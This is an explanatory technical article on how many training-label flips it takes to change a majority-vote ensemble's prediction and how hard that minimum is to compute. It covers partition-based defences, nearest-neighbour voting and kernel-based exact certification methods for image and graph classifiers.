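# How many training labels must change to flip a majority-vote ensemble, and how hard is that number to compute?

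## Label flips, votes and the smallest successful attack

A majority-vote ensemble is a classifier that combines several models. Each model votes for a class, and the ensemble predicts the class with the most votes. Practitioners traditionally built ensembles to improve accuracy. More recently, researchers have also used them to defend against data poisoning, an attack in which someone tampers with the training data so that the finished classifier gets certain inputs wrong. If each model trains on only part of the data, a little tampering affects only a few votes. A natural measure of such a defence is the smallest amount of tampering that changes a given prediction. For an attacker who can alter only labels, this is the minimum number of labels they must change. Depending on how the ensemble works, finding that number can take anything from one line of arithmetic to an infeasible amount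 of computing time.

### Training labels and votes

A training set is a list of examples, each of which pairs features (the words of an email, the pixels of a photograph) with a label, the class to which the example supposedly belongs. A label flip changes the label of one example to another class and leaves its features alone. The threat is practical because developers train many classifiers on data scraped from the web or supplied by users, as Rosenfeld points out in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (2020). If an attacker can change only labels, the features are still clean, so the defender can learn from them which inputs resemble each other before using any labels.

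Papers on poisoning use different units to measure the size of an attack. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) also study attackers who insert and delete whole examples. In that setting, a label flip counts as two changes instead of one, because the attacker must delete the old example and insert the relabelled one.

An ensemble consists of N base models, each of which votes for one of K classes. In a "majority vote", the class with the most votes wins, even if it has less than half of them. With ten base models and five classes, three votes can be enough. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the class with the lower index, and so do Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*. An attacker therefore needs only a tie to change the winner from class 2 to class 1, but needs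 a one-vote lead to change it from class 1 to class 2.

Training must also be deterministic, so that the same labels always yield the same votes. Otherwise, the number of flips needed to change the prediction could vary between training runs. Levine and Feizi make training deterministic by sorting the examples beforehand and fixing the random seed.

### Minimal attack size and certified radius

The minimal attack size for a test input is the smallest number of label flips that changes the ensemble's prediction. The certified radius is the largest number of flips that provably cannot change it.

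As an example, three base models sort email into class 1 (spam) and class 2 (legitimate). Each is trained on its own hundred emails. For one incoming message, the table shows how many label flips in a model's training data would make it vote for each class.

| Base model | Present vote | Flips for a vote "spam" | Flips for a vote "legitimate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | spam | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | spam | 0 | 3 |
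| 3 | legitimate | 4 | 0 |

The ensemble classifies the message as spam by two votes to one. To get it through, an attacker must change one of the two spam votes. Model 2's is the easier to change and takes three flips. No choice of two flips changes any vote. The minimal attack size, the smallest number of flips with which some attack succeeds, is therefore 3. The certified radius is the largest number of flips at which every attack fails, so it is always one less than the minimal attack size, which here makes it 2.

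A prediction with a large radius can still be wrong. Rosenfeld states that this kind of certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays the same under attack, so a wrong prediction would have been wrong without the attacker too. He prefers this guarantee for loan or parole decisions, where the worry is that someone doctored the data to force a particular outcome.

Some researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly and provably keeps classifying correctly under a given number of flips. Median certified robustness summarizes certified accuracy across attack sizes in one number, but papers define it differently. Levine and Feizi report the attack size at which certified accuracy is 50% of all test inputs. Mohgaonkar and colleagues use half of the inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly before any flips, which gives a figure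 at least as high for the same ensemble.

### One minimum, approached from two sides

The best attack and the best guarantee are two readings of one optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\tilde y}\ \#\{\,j : \tilde y_j \neq y_j\,\}\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_{\tilde y}(x)\neq g_{y}(x)$$

Here y is the list of original labels, ỹ is an altered list, and g is the ensemble trained on the labels in its subscript. Any successful list of flips is a feasible solution, so its length is an upper bound on the minimum. A defender's certificate is a proven lower bound on the certified radius, so a certificate of r rules out every attack with r or fewer flips, which means the minimal attack size is at least r + 1.

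If the attacker in the email example tries model 1 first and finds its five flips, the minimum is at most 5. A defender who sees only the votes knows that at least one vote has to change and that no vote changes without a flip. The minimum is therefore at least 1, which gives a certificate of 0. With only three models, we can find the exact minimum by listing every case. Each model has two possible votes, so there are eight patterns of final votes. "Legitimate" wins in four of them, which take 3, 5, 8 and 12 flips, so the minimum is 3.

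For larger problems, lower bounds often come from a relaxation, which drops some of the conditions and solves the easier problem that remains. Every solution of the original problem still qualifies, so the new minimum cannot be larger than the old one. Mohgaonkar and colleagues use a relaxation to find a lower bound on the number of label flips needed to make one base model predict a chosen class. They require the chosen class to overtake only the class the model currently predicts. For an upper bound, they flip labels one at a time until the chosen class wins. In their experiments, the resulting lower and upper bounds on the ensemble's certified radius largely coincided, and where they did, they gave the exact radius.

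### Two levels

Half of the work is finding the fewest label flips that change each model's vote, such as three for model 2, and the table above uses those numbers as given.

The inner level of the problem is to find the flip cost ρ(i,c), the smallest number of label flips that makes base model i vote for class c. It is zero if the model already votes for c. Finding it requires working out how training turns labels into a prediction, and how hard that is depends on the kind of model. The outer level is to choose which votes to change, given the flip costs. With N base models and K classes, there are K^N patterns of final votes, which is eight in the email example. Levine and Feizi ran ensembles of 50 to 1,000 base models on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Even 50 models allow 10^50 patterns, too many to list.

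Certificates differ in how much they use the inner level. A black-box certificate uses only the votes and assumes that one flip can change the vote of any base model trained on that label. When the models have separate training data, this assumption reduces the certificate to a one-line formula. A white-box certificate uses the inner workings of the base models to find how many flips it takes to change each one's vote. For the incoming email, the black-box certificate is 0 and the white-box certificate is 2. Both are valid, but the black-box one is weak because no single flip can change the vote of model 1 or model 2.

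### What makes a case easy or hard

If every vote takes the same number of label flips to change, the attacker only has to count votes. When the numbers differ, the attacker must also choose which votes to change and to which class, because the changes that narrow the gap fastest may need the most flips. Changing a vote from the leading class to its challenger narrows the gap by two, while changing it to a third class narrows the gap by one but may take far fewer flips.

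The reach of a training example is the set of base models whose training data contain it. In Levine and Feizi's design, every example belongs to exactly one subset, so a flip reaches one model, and the number of flips an attack needs is the sum of the flips needed to change each targeted model's vote. Only the labels have to stay separate to defend against label flips, so in their variant for this threat, each base model learns from the features of the whole training set but sees only the labels of its own subset. Bagging, an older technique, trains each model on an independent random sample, and one example can land in several samples. A single flip may then affect several models at once, so counting the flips needed for each model separately and adding them can overstate how many labels the attacker has to change.

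The minimum number of label flips also depends on the attacker's aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the prediction becomes any other class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it becomes one chosen class. The untargeted minimum is the smallest of the K − 1 targeted minima, but it can be easier to compute than a targeted one. An untargeted attack only needs some rival to overtake the leader, while a targeted attack must also keep every other class below the chosen one.

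The analysis so far concerns a single test input. Levine and Feizi let the attacker use the whole budget on each test input, with a different set of flips for each. A real attacker poisons one training set, so the same flips must work against all inputs together. Two test inputs may each have a minimal attack size of 3 even though no single set of three flips changes both predictions, so evaluating inputs separately can understate an ensemble's robustness. The robustness of many predictions against one poisoned training set is called collective robustness. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes Hash Bagging as a design meant to improve it.

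### Hard problems, and how to prove that a problem is hard

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the size of the input. Erickson (2017), in *NP-Hardness*, calls this a minimal requirement for efficiency. For N = 1,000 base models, N² steps is a million steps, while 2^N steps is more than 10^300 steps.

The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The question "Can r flips change this prediction?" is in NP if training takes polynomial time, because a list of flips proves a "yes" and can be checked by retraining and counting the votes. A defender wants to establish a "no", which has no obvious short proof. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Erickson notes that most people in the field believe no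 such algorithm exists, though nobody has proved this.

Some NP-hard problems are hard only when the numbers in them are huge. Subset sum is the problem of deciding whether some of n given whole numbers add up to a target T. An algorithm that fills in a table of reachable sums solves it in about n × T steps. But a target near 10^18 takes only 60 binary digits to write down, and the table would need about 10^18 columns, which is impractical. Such an algorithm is called pseudo-polynomial because its running time is polynomial in the values of the numbers but exponential in their number of digits. The numbers in label-flip problems tend to be small because they count votes or training examples. A pseudo-polynomial algorithm runs in polynomial time if its numbers never exceed those counts.

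An integer program is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints whose variables must be whole numbers. The outer level fits this form. It has one variable for each model and class, which equals 1 if the model ends up voting for that class and 0 if not. The objective is the total number of label flips needed to produce those votes, and the constraints require each model to vote for exactly one class and the new class to win. Integer programs are NP-hard in general, although many specific ones are easy to solve.

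The direction of the translation is a common source of error. To prove a new problem hard, one must translate a problem already known to be hard into the new one. For example, subset sum asks whether some of a given list of numbers add up to a target T, and it is known to be NP-hard. It translates into the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Each number becomes an item whose weight and value both equal that number, and the weight limit is T. The best knapsack then has value T exactly when some of the numbers add up to T. A fast algorithm for knapsack would therefore solve subset sum fast, so knapsack is also NP-hard.

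The reverse translation, from a problem into knapsack, does not prove that the problem is hard. Finding the largest number in a list is easy, but it also translates into knapsack if each number becomes the value of an item with weight 1 and the weight limit is 1. OpenDSA's *NP-Completeness Proofs*, a textbook page from Virginia Tech, explains that a backwards reduction means only that "we have found a (known) hard way to solve" the problem.

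Mohgaonkar and colleagues translate the untargeted outer problem for separate training subsets into a version of knapsack. This gives a way to solve the problem in only about K × N² steps, because the knapsack weights count votes. It doesn't show that the problem is NP-hard, even though knapsack is, because that would require a translation in the other direction. They also say it is NP-hard to find the exact number of flips that moves one of their base models to a chosen class. Their derivation writes this task as an integer program with one yes-or-no variable for each training example and class, which shows only that a solver could take exponential time on it. A proof of hardness would have to start with a known hard problem and build a training set from it.

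## Separate training subsets, assuming one flip changes a vote

The easiest ensemble to analyse gives each training label to exactly one base model. Levine and Feizi's Semi-Supervised Deep Partition Aggregation (SS-DPA) does this, and adapts their more general defence, DPA, to label flips. A short formula computes a certificate from the vote counts. If one flip is enough to change any model's vote to any class, the formula gives the exact certified radius.

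### Sorting the data without the labels

Before training, the defender sorts all examples by their features alone. For images, Levine and Feizi sort by pixel values in dictionary order. They then assign the sorted examples to N subsets in turn, returning to subset 1 after subset N. Label flips don't affect the order, so each example stays in its subset. Base model i uses only the labels in subset i. One flip therefore affects only one base model, and r flips can change at most r votes.

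If the split depended on the labels, a flip could move an example from one subset to another and affect two models. Assigning each image by the sum of its pixel values, as DPA does, also avoids this but produces subsets of uneven size. Accuracy tends to rise steeply with the first few examples and then level off, so models trained on small subsets lose more accuracy than those trained on large ones gain. Levine and Feizi compared sorting with pixel sums on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. With 3,000 subsets, the median number of certified flips was 645 with sorting and 606 with pixel sums.

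The guarantee assumes that no image appears twice with different labels. Levine and Feizi checked that their datasets contain no such repeats. If a dataset had them, they would send all copies of an image to the same subset and count any change to the copies' labels as one flip.

Because the attack leaves the images unchanged, all base models can share a feature extractor trained on the whole unlabelled dataset. The attack doesn't change the extractor, so a flipped label can't influence another model through it. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi used RotNet, a network that learns features by predicting how far an image has been rotated. On CIFAR-10 they used SimCLR, which learns to match two altered versions of the same picture. They trained the extractor once and fitted a separate classifier on top of it for each subset, which kept the amount of computation low even with many subsets.

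The shared features make a large difference. With CIFAR-10 split into 1,000 subsets, each base model has 50 labelled images. The SS-DPA models averaged 75.83% accuracy, while the DPA models, which learned from their 50 images alone, averaged 23.20%. The two designs also used different networks, so the features may not explain the whole difference.

### Half the gap

Let a be the winning class and n_c the number of votes for class c. Let t_c be 1 if class c has a lower index than a, and so wins a tie against it, and 0 otherwise. Class a stays ahead of c as long as

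$$n_a \geq n_c + t_c$$

An attacker with r flips can change at most r votes. The most damaging way to use them is to move every vote from a to the same rival, because each move takes one vote from a and gives one to c. After r such moves, a still wins if n_a − r ≥ n_c + r + t_c. This must hold for every rival, so the largest r that is certain to be safe is

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_a - \max_{c \neq a}\,(n_c + t_c)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

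This certificate is valid however many flips it takes to change a vote, provided only that training is deterministic and each flip affects at most one model. If one flip can change any vote to any class, the certificate is also exact. The attacker can then move r + 1 votes with r + 1 flips, which puts the strongest rival ahead, so the minimal attack size is r + 1.

Suppose seven base models cast 4, 2 and 1 votes for classes 1, 2 and 3. Class 1 wins, and it would also win any tie because it has the lowest index. It leads class 2, its strongest rival, by 2 votes, and half of that lead gives a certified radius of 1. One flip can at most produce a tie of three votes each between classes 1 and 2, which class 1 wins. A second flip makes class 2 win by 4 votes to 2, so the minimal attack size is 2.

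The tie rule can change the answer. If class 2 had four votes and class 1 had two, class 1 would need only a tie to win. The formula would then give half of 4 − 3, which rounds down to 0, and a single flip would be enough to change the prediction.

Computing the certificate takes one pass over the N votes to count them and two passes over the K totals to find the winner and its strongest rival, so the time is linear in N + K. For 1,000 models and ten classes, this is about a thousand steps. Training takes far longer. Levine and Feizi report 0.33 minutes per subset for 1,000 subsets of CIFAR-10, or five and a half hours on one graphics processor, not counting the feature extractor. The base models are trained independently, so several machines can share the work.

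### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Levine and Feizi published these SS-DPA results at ICLR 2021. Clean accuracy is the share of test images that the ensemble classifies correctly without an attack.

| Dataset | Subsets | Labels per subset | Average base model accuracy | Clean accuracy | Median certified flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 80.77% | 95.62% | 485 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 57.65% | 93.90% | 645 |
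| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 89.06% | 90.89% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 86.25% | 90.33% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 75.83% | 89.02% | 392 |

The best earlier certificate against label flips, which Rosenfeld and colleagues derived from random relabelling, had a median of 175 flips on CIFAR-10 and fewer than 200 on MNIST. SS-DPA more than doubled the CIFAR-10 median. It more than tripled the MNIST median to 645 flips, which is still only about 1% of the 60,000 MNIST labels.

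The formula cannot certify more than N/2 flips, because a unanimous vote gives a gap of only N. The CIFAR-10 ensemble, with 50 subsets, had already reached this ceiling of 25. Its reported median of 25 looks one flip too high, because a unanimous vote certifies 25 flips only for the class with the lowest index. Any other class would lose a 25–25 tie to a class with a lower index, so its certificate is 24. Each published median is probably the attack size at which certified accuracy first drops below half, which is one more than the largest size certified for half of the images.

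More subsets raise the ceiling but leave each model with less data. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 1,000 subsets lowered clean accuracy by less than two percentage points and raised the median almost sixteenfold. On MNIST, going from 1,200 to 3,000 subsets raised the ceiling from 600 to 1,500, but the median grew by only a third. With 3,000 subsets, models had only 20 labels each and were wrong much more often, which narrowed the gap in votes.

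Without shared features, extra subsets can reduce robustness. DPA's median robustness on CIFAR-10, measured in inserted or deleted images, fell from 9 with 50 subsets to 5 with 250. With 1,000 subsets, clean accuracy was below 50%, so there was no median to report.

The number of subsets a dataset can be split into without losing accuracy depends on how much data each model needs. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* estimates the maximum number of base models by dividing the size of the dataset by the sample complexity, which is the number of examples a model needs to learn the task. If 200 examples are enough, a dataset of 50,000 supports about 250 models.

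*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on how much general poisoning any learner can withstand. If the conjecture is true, DPA comes within a constant factor of that limit when its base models use the most data-efficient learning method. That is an argument for the basic design, but a constant factor can hide a large difference in the number of flips. The conjecture also doesn't settle how many subsets to use in practice, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues later questioned the case for very many of them by directly measuring how many flips are needed.

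### When the formula is exact

The formula gives the true minimum whenever some set of r + 1 flips changes the prediction. Mohgaonkar and colleagues give a sufficient condition: at least r + 1 of the models voting for the winner must each switch to the same strongest rival after one flip. The other models need not be that sensitive. A strongest rival is a class with the largest n_c + t_c, and there can be more than one.

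The exact condition depends on whether G, the number that the formula halves, is odd or even. With r + 1 flips, the attacker can narrow the gap by at most 2(r + 1).

- If G is odd, the attacker has to close the gap by exactly that much. Every flip must move a vote straight from the winner to the same strongest rival, so the sufficient condition is also necessary.
- If G is even, the attacker can afford one less effective flip. It is enough if r flips each move a vote from the winner to the same strongest rival and one more flip, in another model, either takes a vote from the winner or gives one to that rival. Alternatively, all r + 1 flips can move votes from the winner to a class that is one vote further behind.

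In the example with 4, 2 and 1 votes, G is 2. Suppose that only one of the four models voting for class 1 would switch to class 2 after a single flip, but that the model voting for class 3 would too. Flipping one label for each of these two models changes the votes to 3, 4 and 0, so class 2 wins. The formula's answer of 2 is correct, even though three models don't satisfy the one-flip assumption. Moving two votes from class 1 to class 3 would also work, leaving 2, 2 and 3.

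In every other case, the formula underestimates the number of flips needed. If changing any vote to any class takes exactly q flips, the attacker must still change r + 1 votes, so the true minimum is q(r + 1). With q = 10, the example needs 20 flips instead of 2. If the number of flips per vote differs between models or classes, counting votes is not enough to find the minimum.

A defender who knows only the votes cannot prove a better bound, because base models that change after one flip could have cast the same votes. The assumption is more plausible for a model trained on 20 labels than for one trained on 1,000. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that the black-box certificate matched their white-box certificate once the subsets were small enough. The two were also close for large subsets when the training method produced unstable base models, whose votes a few flips could change.

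### One label, one vote

Levine and Feizi also tested the extreme case, with one label per base model. The task was to tell the digits 1 and 7 apart, with 13,007 training images. They first grouped the images into two clusters without using the labels. Each base model votes for the label of its one labelled image if the test image is in the same cluster, and for the other digit otherwise. With only two classes, flipping that label always reverses the vote, so the one-flip assumption always holds here.

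The ensemble had a clean accuracy of 95.5%, and every correct prediction was certified against 5,952 flips, or 45.8% of all labels. This figure is so high because the task is unusually easy, as the images already fall into two groups that match the digits.

The assumption holds for nearest-neighbour voting with any number of classes. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier finds the k training examples most similar to the test input and predicts the most common label among them. Each neighbour works like a base model that has one training example and always votes for its label. Label flips do not change the features, so the neighbours stay the same. Flipping a neighbour's label moves exactly one vote to whichever class the attacker wants, and flipping any other label has no effect. The half-the-gap formula therefore gives the exact certified radius. If seven neighbours have labels split 4, 2 and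 1 as before, the attacker needs two flips.

If several examples are equally far from the test input, the rule for choosing among them must not depend on their labels. Otherwise, flipping a label could change which examples are chosen as neighbours.

*Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues) proves the half-the-gap bound for attackers who can also add, remove and alter whole examples. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours had higher certified accuracy than DPA at similar clean accuracy, partly because altering one example can affect two DPA models but only one neighbour's vote. A label flip also affects at most one vote in SS-DPA, so the comparison doesn't show that nearest neighbours would beat SS-DPA under label flips.

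The number of neighbours, k, involves much the same trade-off as the number of subsets. The certificate cannot exceed k/2, so a larger k allows larger certificates, but it also brings in less similar examples. Jia and colleagues found that smaller values of k gave higher clean accuracy, but certified accuracy fell sooner as the attack grew. Better features helped here too. With 500 poisoned examples on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy improved by 43.0% when they took the features from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. They assumed that nobody had poisoned CLIP.

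The simple count works for one test input at a time. *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning* (Ihara Centurion, Chubarian and colleagues, 2023) studies how to change as many predictions as possible with a limited number of flips when there are two classes. Its algorithm randomly splits the data into small clusters, so that most points have all their neighbours in their own cluster. It tries every set of flips within each cluster, then finds the best way to divide the allowed flips among the clusters.

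For n points with d features each, the expected number of changed predictions is at most εn below the best possible, where ε is an error rate chosen in advance. The running time is

$$n \cdot 2^{2^{O(d + k/\varepsilon)}}$$

With two features, three neighbours and ε = 0.1, the sum d + k/ε is 32. Even if the constant hidden in the O were 1, the bound would have more than a billion digits. But it is an upper bound for this one algorithm and doesn't prove that the problem is hard.

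## How many flips change a single base model

When some votes take more than one flip to change, the defender needs to know each base model's vote and the number of flips ρ(i,c) needed to change it.

### Labels first, then training

A flip cost is the solution to a problem with two levels. The attacker picks the labels, and training then picks the model that fits those labels best:

$$\min_{\tilde y}\ \#\{\,j:\tilde y_j\neq y_j\,\}\quad\text{subject to}\quad f_\theta(x)=c,\quad \theta\in\arg\min_{\theta'} L(\theta',\tilde y)$$

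Here f is the base model, θ its parameters and L the loss that training minimises. The last condition is itself an optimisation problem whose solution can change whenever the labels change.

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012) studied a closely related problem in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a boundary that stays as far as possible from the examples on either side. Their attacker has a fixed number of flips and wants to raise the SVM's error on a whole test set. They argue that choosing flips by looking at the current classifier is unreliable, because each flip can change the classifier and therefore the effect of the next flip. They also tried to find the best 20 flips among 300 labels by exhaustive search, which would have meant checking more than 7 × 10^30 combinations, and gave up after a month on a 12-core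 workstation.

ALFA is a heuristic that looks for labels that the original classifier fits badly but a retrained classifier would fit well. It first allows fractional flips, then alternates between finding the best classifier for the current labels and the best labels for the current classifier. After 5 to 10 rounds, it flips the labels with the largest fractions. For 300 examples, this took about three seconds. On one synthetic dataset, flipping 20 of 100 labels raised the error of an SVM from 3.2% to 32.4%, while 20 random flips hardly changed it. Like any successful attack, ALFA gives only an upper bound on the number of flips needed.

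### Training as a list of constraints

Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, solve the two-level problem exactly with a method called LabelCert. They also start from an SVM. Code the two classes as +1 and −1, and let Q_jl be the kernel, a measure of how similar training examples j and l are. Training an SVM without a bias term then amounts to solving

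$$\min_{\alpha}\ \frac12\sum_{j,l} y_j y_l\,\alpha_j\alpha_l\,Q_{jl}-\sum_j \alpha_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le\alpha_j\le C$$

The number α_j, called a dual variable, determines how much example j counts in predictions. C is a constant that the developer chooses, and it limits the influence of any one example. For a test input x, let w_j be the kernel value between x and example j. The SVM predicts the sign of the score

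$$\sum_j y_j\,\alpha_j\,w_j$$

This training problem is convex, so a solution is optimal exactly when it satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. If an α_j lies strictly between 0 and C, the slope of the objective with respect to it must be zero. If it is 0, increasing it must not lower the objective, and if it is C, decreasing it must not lower the objective. LabelCert replaces the training step with these conditions, which leaves a single optimisation problem over both the labels and the dual variables.

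Two yes-or-no variables per example record which of the three possibilities applies, and a third records whether the label is +1 or −1. The remaining difficulty is that the conditions multiply variables by each other, which an integer program does not allow. Because a label can only be +1 or −1, linear inequalities can express these products exactly. For instance, the product z_j of the altered label and α_j satisfies

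$$-\alpha_j\le z_j\le\alpha_j,\qquad \alpha_j-C(1-\tilde y_j)\le z_j\le C(1+\tilde y_j)-\alpha_j$$

With a label of +1, these inequalities force z_j = α_j, and with −1 they force z_j = −α_j. The result is a mixed-integer program, where only some variables must be whole numbers. A solver looks for the labels, with at most r flips, that push the score furthest towards the other class. If the score still keeps its sign, r flips cannot change the prediction. Repeating this for r = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the sign changes gives the smallest number of flips that changes the prediction.

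For n training labels, the program has 3n yes-or-no variables with two classes and 3Kn + K − 1 with K classes. A base model with 1,000 labels and ten classes would need 30,009 variables. In the worst case, the solver's time grows exponentially with the number of variables. Mohgaonkar and colleagues put the practical limit at a few hundred labels.

Sabanayagam and colleagues therefore tested LabelCert on graphs, such as citation networks, where developers often have few labels. On a two-class version of the Cora-ML network with 20 labels, one flip was often enough to change a prediction, but how often depended heavily on the model. The most robust architecture kept 79.1% of test nodes provably correct against one flip, while a plain network that ignores the links between nodes kept only 22.7%. With four flips, no prediction was safe for any architecture. These results make it plausible that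 one flip can change the vote of a model with very few labels, as the black-box certificate assumes.

For more than two classes, Sabanayagam and colleagues also give a faster but inexact version. It finds the lowest score that the attacker can give the predicted class and the highest score they can give each rival, allowing a different set of flips for each score. A real attacker must use the same flips for all of them, so this version may underestimate robustness but never overestimates it. On the Citeseer network, it mostly gave the same certified accuracy as the exact version.

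### Very wide networks as kernel methods

LabelCert is a method for SVMs, but it also applies to neural networks if they are wide enough. The width of a network is the number of units in a layer. As a network gets wider, each parameter has to move less during training, and the network increasingly behaves like a linear model whose features are its gradients at the start of training. The similarity of two inputs is then the inner product of their gradients, averaged over random starting parameters:

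$$Q_{jl}=\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\langle\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_j),\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_l)\rangle\big]$$

This is the neural tangent kernel, which depends on the network's architecture and the features of the two inputs, but not on any label. In the limit of infinite width, a network trained with the SVM loss makes the same predictions as an SVM with this kernel, and one trained with a regularised squared error makes the same predictions as kernel regression, which fits the labels as if they were numbers. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) had already used the link to SVMs to certify networks against attackers who alter features, though its certificate was not exact.

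Because the kernel already averages over starting parameters, the defender doesn't need to fix a random seed to make these models deterministic.

### When every example counts the same

Mohgaonkar and colleagues found a condition that removes the inner level of the problem. Their method, ScaLabelCert, builds on LabelCert but needs no integer program to find the fewest flips that change a model's prediction. The condition uses each training example's row sum, which is the sum of the absolute kernel values between that example and all training examples, itself included. If C times the largest row sum is at most 1, every α_j equals C, whatever the labels are.

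The proof takes one line of calculus. The slope of the training objective with respect to α_j is

$$y_j\sum_l y_l\,\alpha_l\,Q_{jl}-1\ \le\ C\sum_l|Q_{jl}|-1\ \le\ 0$$

The first inequality holds because multiplying a term by labels of +1 or −1 cannot make it larger than its absolute value, and because no α_l exceeds C. The second is the condition itself. Increasing any α_j therefore never raises the objective, whatever the labels and the other dual variables are. From any permitted values, raising the dual variables to C one at a time never makes the solution worse, so setting them all to C is optimal. If every Q_jj is positive, this is the only optimum, because the slope is strictly negative while α_j is below C.

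If the largest row sum is 5, for example, any C up to 0.2 satisfies the condition. All dual variables then equal C, and since multiplying a score by a positive constant doesn't change its sign, C drops out of the prediction:

$$\text{prediction}=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_j y_j\,w_j\Big)$$

The model is now a weighted vote of the training labels. Each label's weight is the similarity between its example and the test input. Flipping one label doesn't change the weight of any other, which removes the obstacle that Xiao and colleagues described. The k-nearest-neighbour classifier is a special case in which the k neighbours have weight 1 and all other examples have weight 0.

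### Flipping the largest contributions first

With two classes, let a_j be label j's contribution to the current prediction. It equals the size of w_j, with a plus sign if the label supports the prediction and a minus sign if it opposes it. Let S be the sum of all contributions. Flipping label j turns a_j into −a_j and so lowers the sum by 2a_j. A set F of flips therefore changes the prediction exactly when

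$$\sum_{j\in F}a_j>\frac S2$$

To find the smallest such set, sort the contributions from largest to smallest and flip them in that order until their sum exceeds S/2.

Suppose an SVM has five training labels and classifies a message as spam, with spam coded as +1:

| Training example | Weight | Label | Contribution to "spam" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | spam | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | spam | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | legitimate | −3 |
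| 4 | 3 | spam | 3 |
| 5 | −2 | legitimate | 2 |

Example 5 has a negative weight because it is dissimilar to the message, so its label "legitimate" counts in favour of "spam". The contributions add up to 11, so the attacker must flip labels whose contributions total more than 5.5. The largest contribution is only 5, but the two largest add up to 9, so the attacker needs two flips. The first flip lowers the score to 1, which still counts as spam, and the second lowers it to −7, which makes the message legitimate.

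An exchange argument shows that no other strategy needs fewer flips. Suppose some set of k flips changes the prediction but omits one of the k largest contributions. It must then include a contribution no larger than the omitted one. Swapping in the omitted one for it doesn't lower the sum, so the new set also changes the prediction. Repeating this gives the k largest contributions, so if any k flips work, those do too. The first k at which the algorithm succeeds is therefore the minimum.

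Sorting takes time proportional to n log n, and adding up the contributions takes time proportional to n. For 50,000 labels, the two together take roughly 800,000 steps. LabelCert would need an integer program with 150,000 yes-or-no variables for the same two-class model.

### More than two classes

For K classes, Mohgaonkar and colleagues train one SVM per class to separate that class from all the others, and predict the class with the highest score. The condition on C doesn't depend on the labels, so it applies to all K SVMs. After dropping a term that is the same for every class, the score of class c is the sum of the weights of the examples labelled c.

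To make a rival c overtake the predicted class a, the attacker has to close the gap between their scores. The most that one flip can narrow it depends on the present label and the sign of the weight:

| Present label | Weight | Best new label | Gap narrows by |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | positive | c | 2w |
| c | negative | a | 2\|w\| |
| another class | positive | c | w |
| another class | negative | a | \|w\| |

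All other flips are useless. The same greedy algorithm applies. It sorts the examples by how much flipping each one can narrow the gap, largest first, and flips them in that order until the total reduction exceeds the gap. Running it for each of the K − 1 rivals and taking the smallest result gives the fewest flips that change the prediction to any other class. This takes time proportional to K × n log n.

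This calculation ignores third classes, which may end up ahead of both a and c. An untargeted attack still succeeds in that case, with the same number of flips, because the prediction has changed. The smallest of the K − 1 results is therefore exact.

If nine training labels all have weight 1, with five for class 1, four for class 2 and none for class 3, the model predicts class 1. Class 2 is one point behind, and changing one label from class 1 to class 2 narrows the gap by two, so class 2 needs one flip to overtake class 1. Class 3 is five points behind and needs three. The model's certified radius is 0 because one flip can change its prediction.

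### A chosen class

A white-box certificate for an ensemble requires knowing how many label flips it takes to make a base model predict each particular class, and that number does depend on third classes. In the example, three flips from class 1 to class 3 leave scores of 2, 4 and 3, so class 3 beats class 1 but the model predicts class 2.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues therefore bound this number from above and below. The greedy algorithm above gives the lower bound because it ignores third classes. It takes n log n steps per class.

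The upper bound comes from an algorithm that flips labels one at a time until the chosen class leads, each time picking the flip that most narrows the gap between that class and the current leader. Changing a label from the leader to the chosen class usually narrows the gap by twice the label's weight, but by less if the runner-up would then take the lead. The algorithm therefore caps the gain at the label's weight plus the leader's margin over the runner-up. Each step scans all n examples and there can be up to n steps, so the running time grows as n².

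In the example, the scores go from 5–4–0 to 4–4–1, 3–4–2, 3–3–3 and finally 2–3–4, so the upper bound is four flips. The lower bound is three, but the true minimum is four. After three flips, class 3 has at most three labels, so classes 1 and 2 have at least six between them. One of those two therefore has at least three, and it wins a tie with class 3 because its index is lower.

### Kernel regression

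Kernel regression also turns labels into a weighted vote, and it does so without any condition like the one on C. If Q is the matrix of kernel values between training examples and q the list of kernel values between them and the test input, the weights are

$$w=(Q+\lambda I)^{-1}q$$

where I is the identity matrix and λ > 0 sets the strength of regularisation. No label appears in this formula, so the greedy algorithms work as before with the new weights.

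The weights can differ a lot from the raw similarities. Suppose two training examples each have kernel value 2 with themselves and 1 with each other, and λ is 1. If their similarities to the test input are 2 and 1, the formula gives weights of 5/8 and 1/8. The first label counts five times as much as the second, even though the first example is only twice as similar to the test input, because the regression adjusts for the similarity between the two examples.

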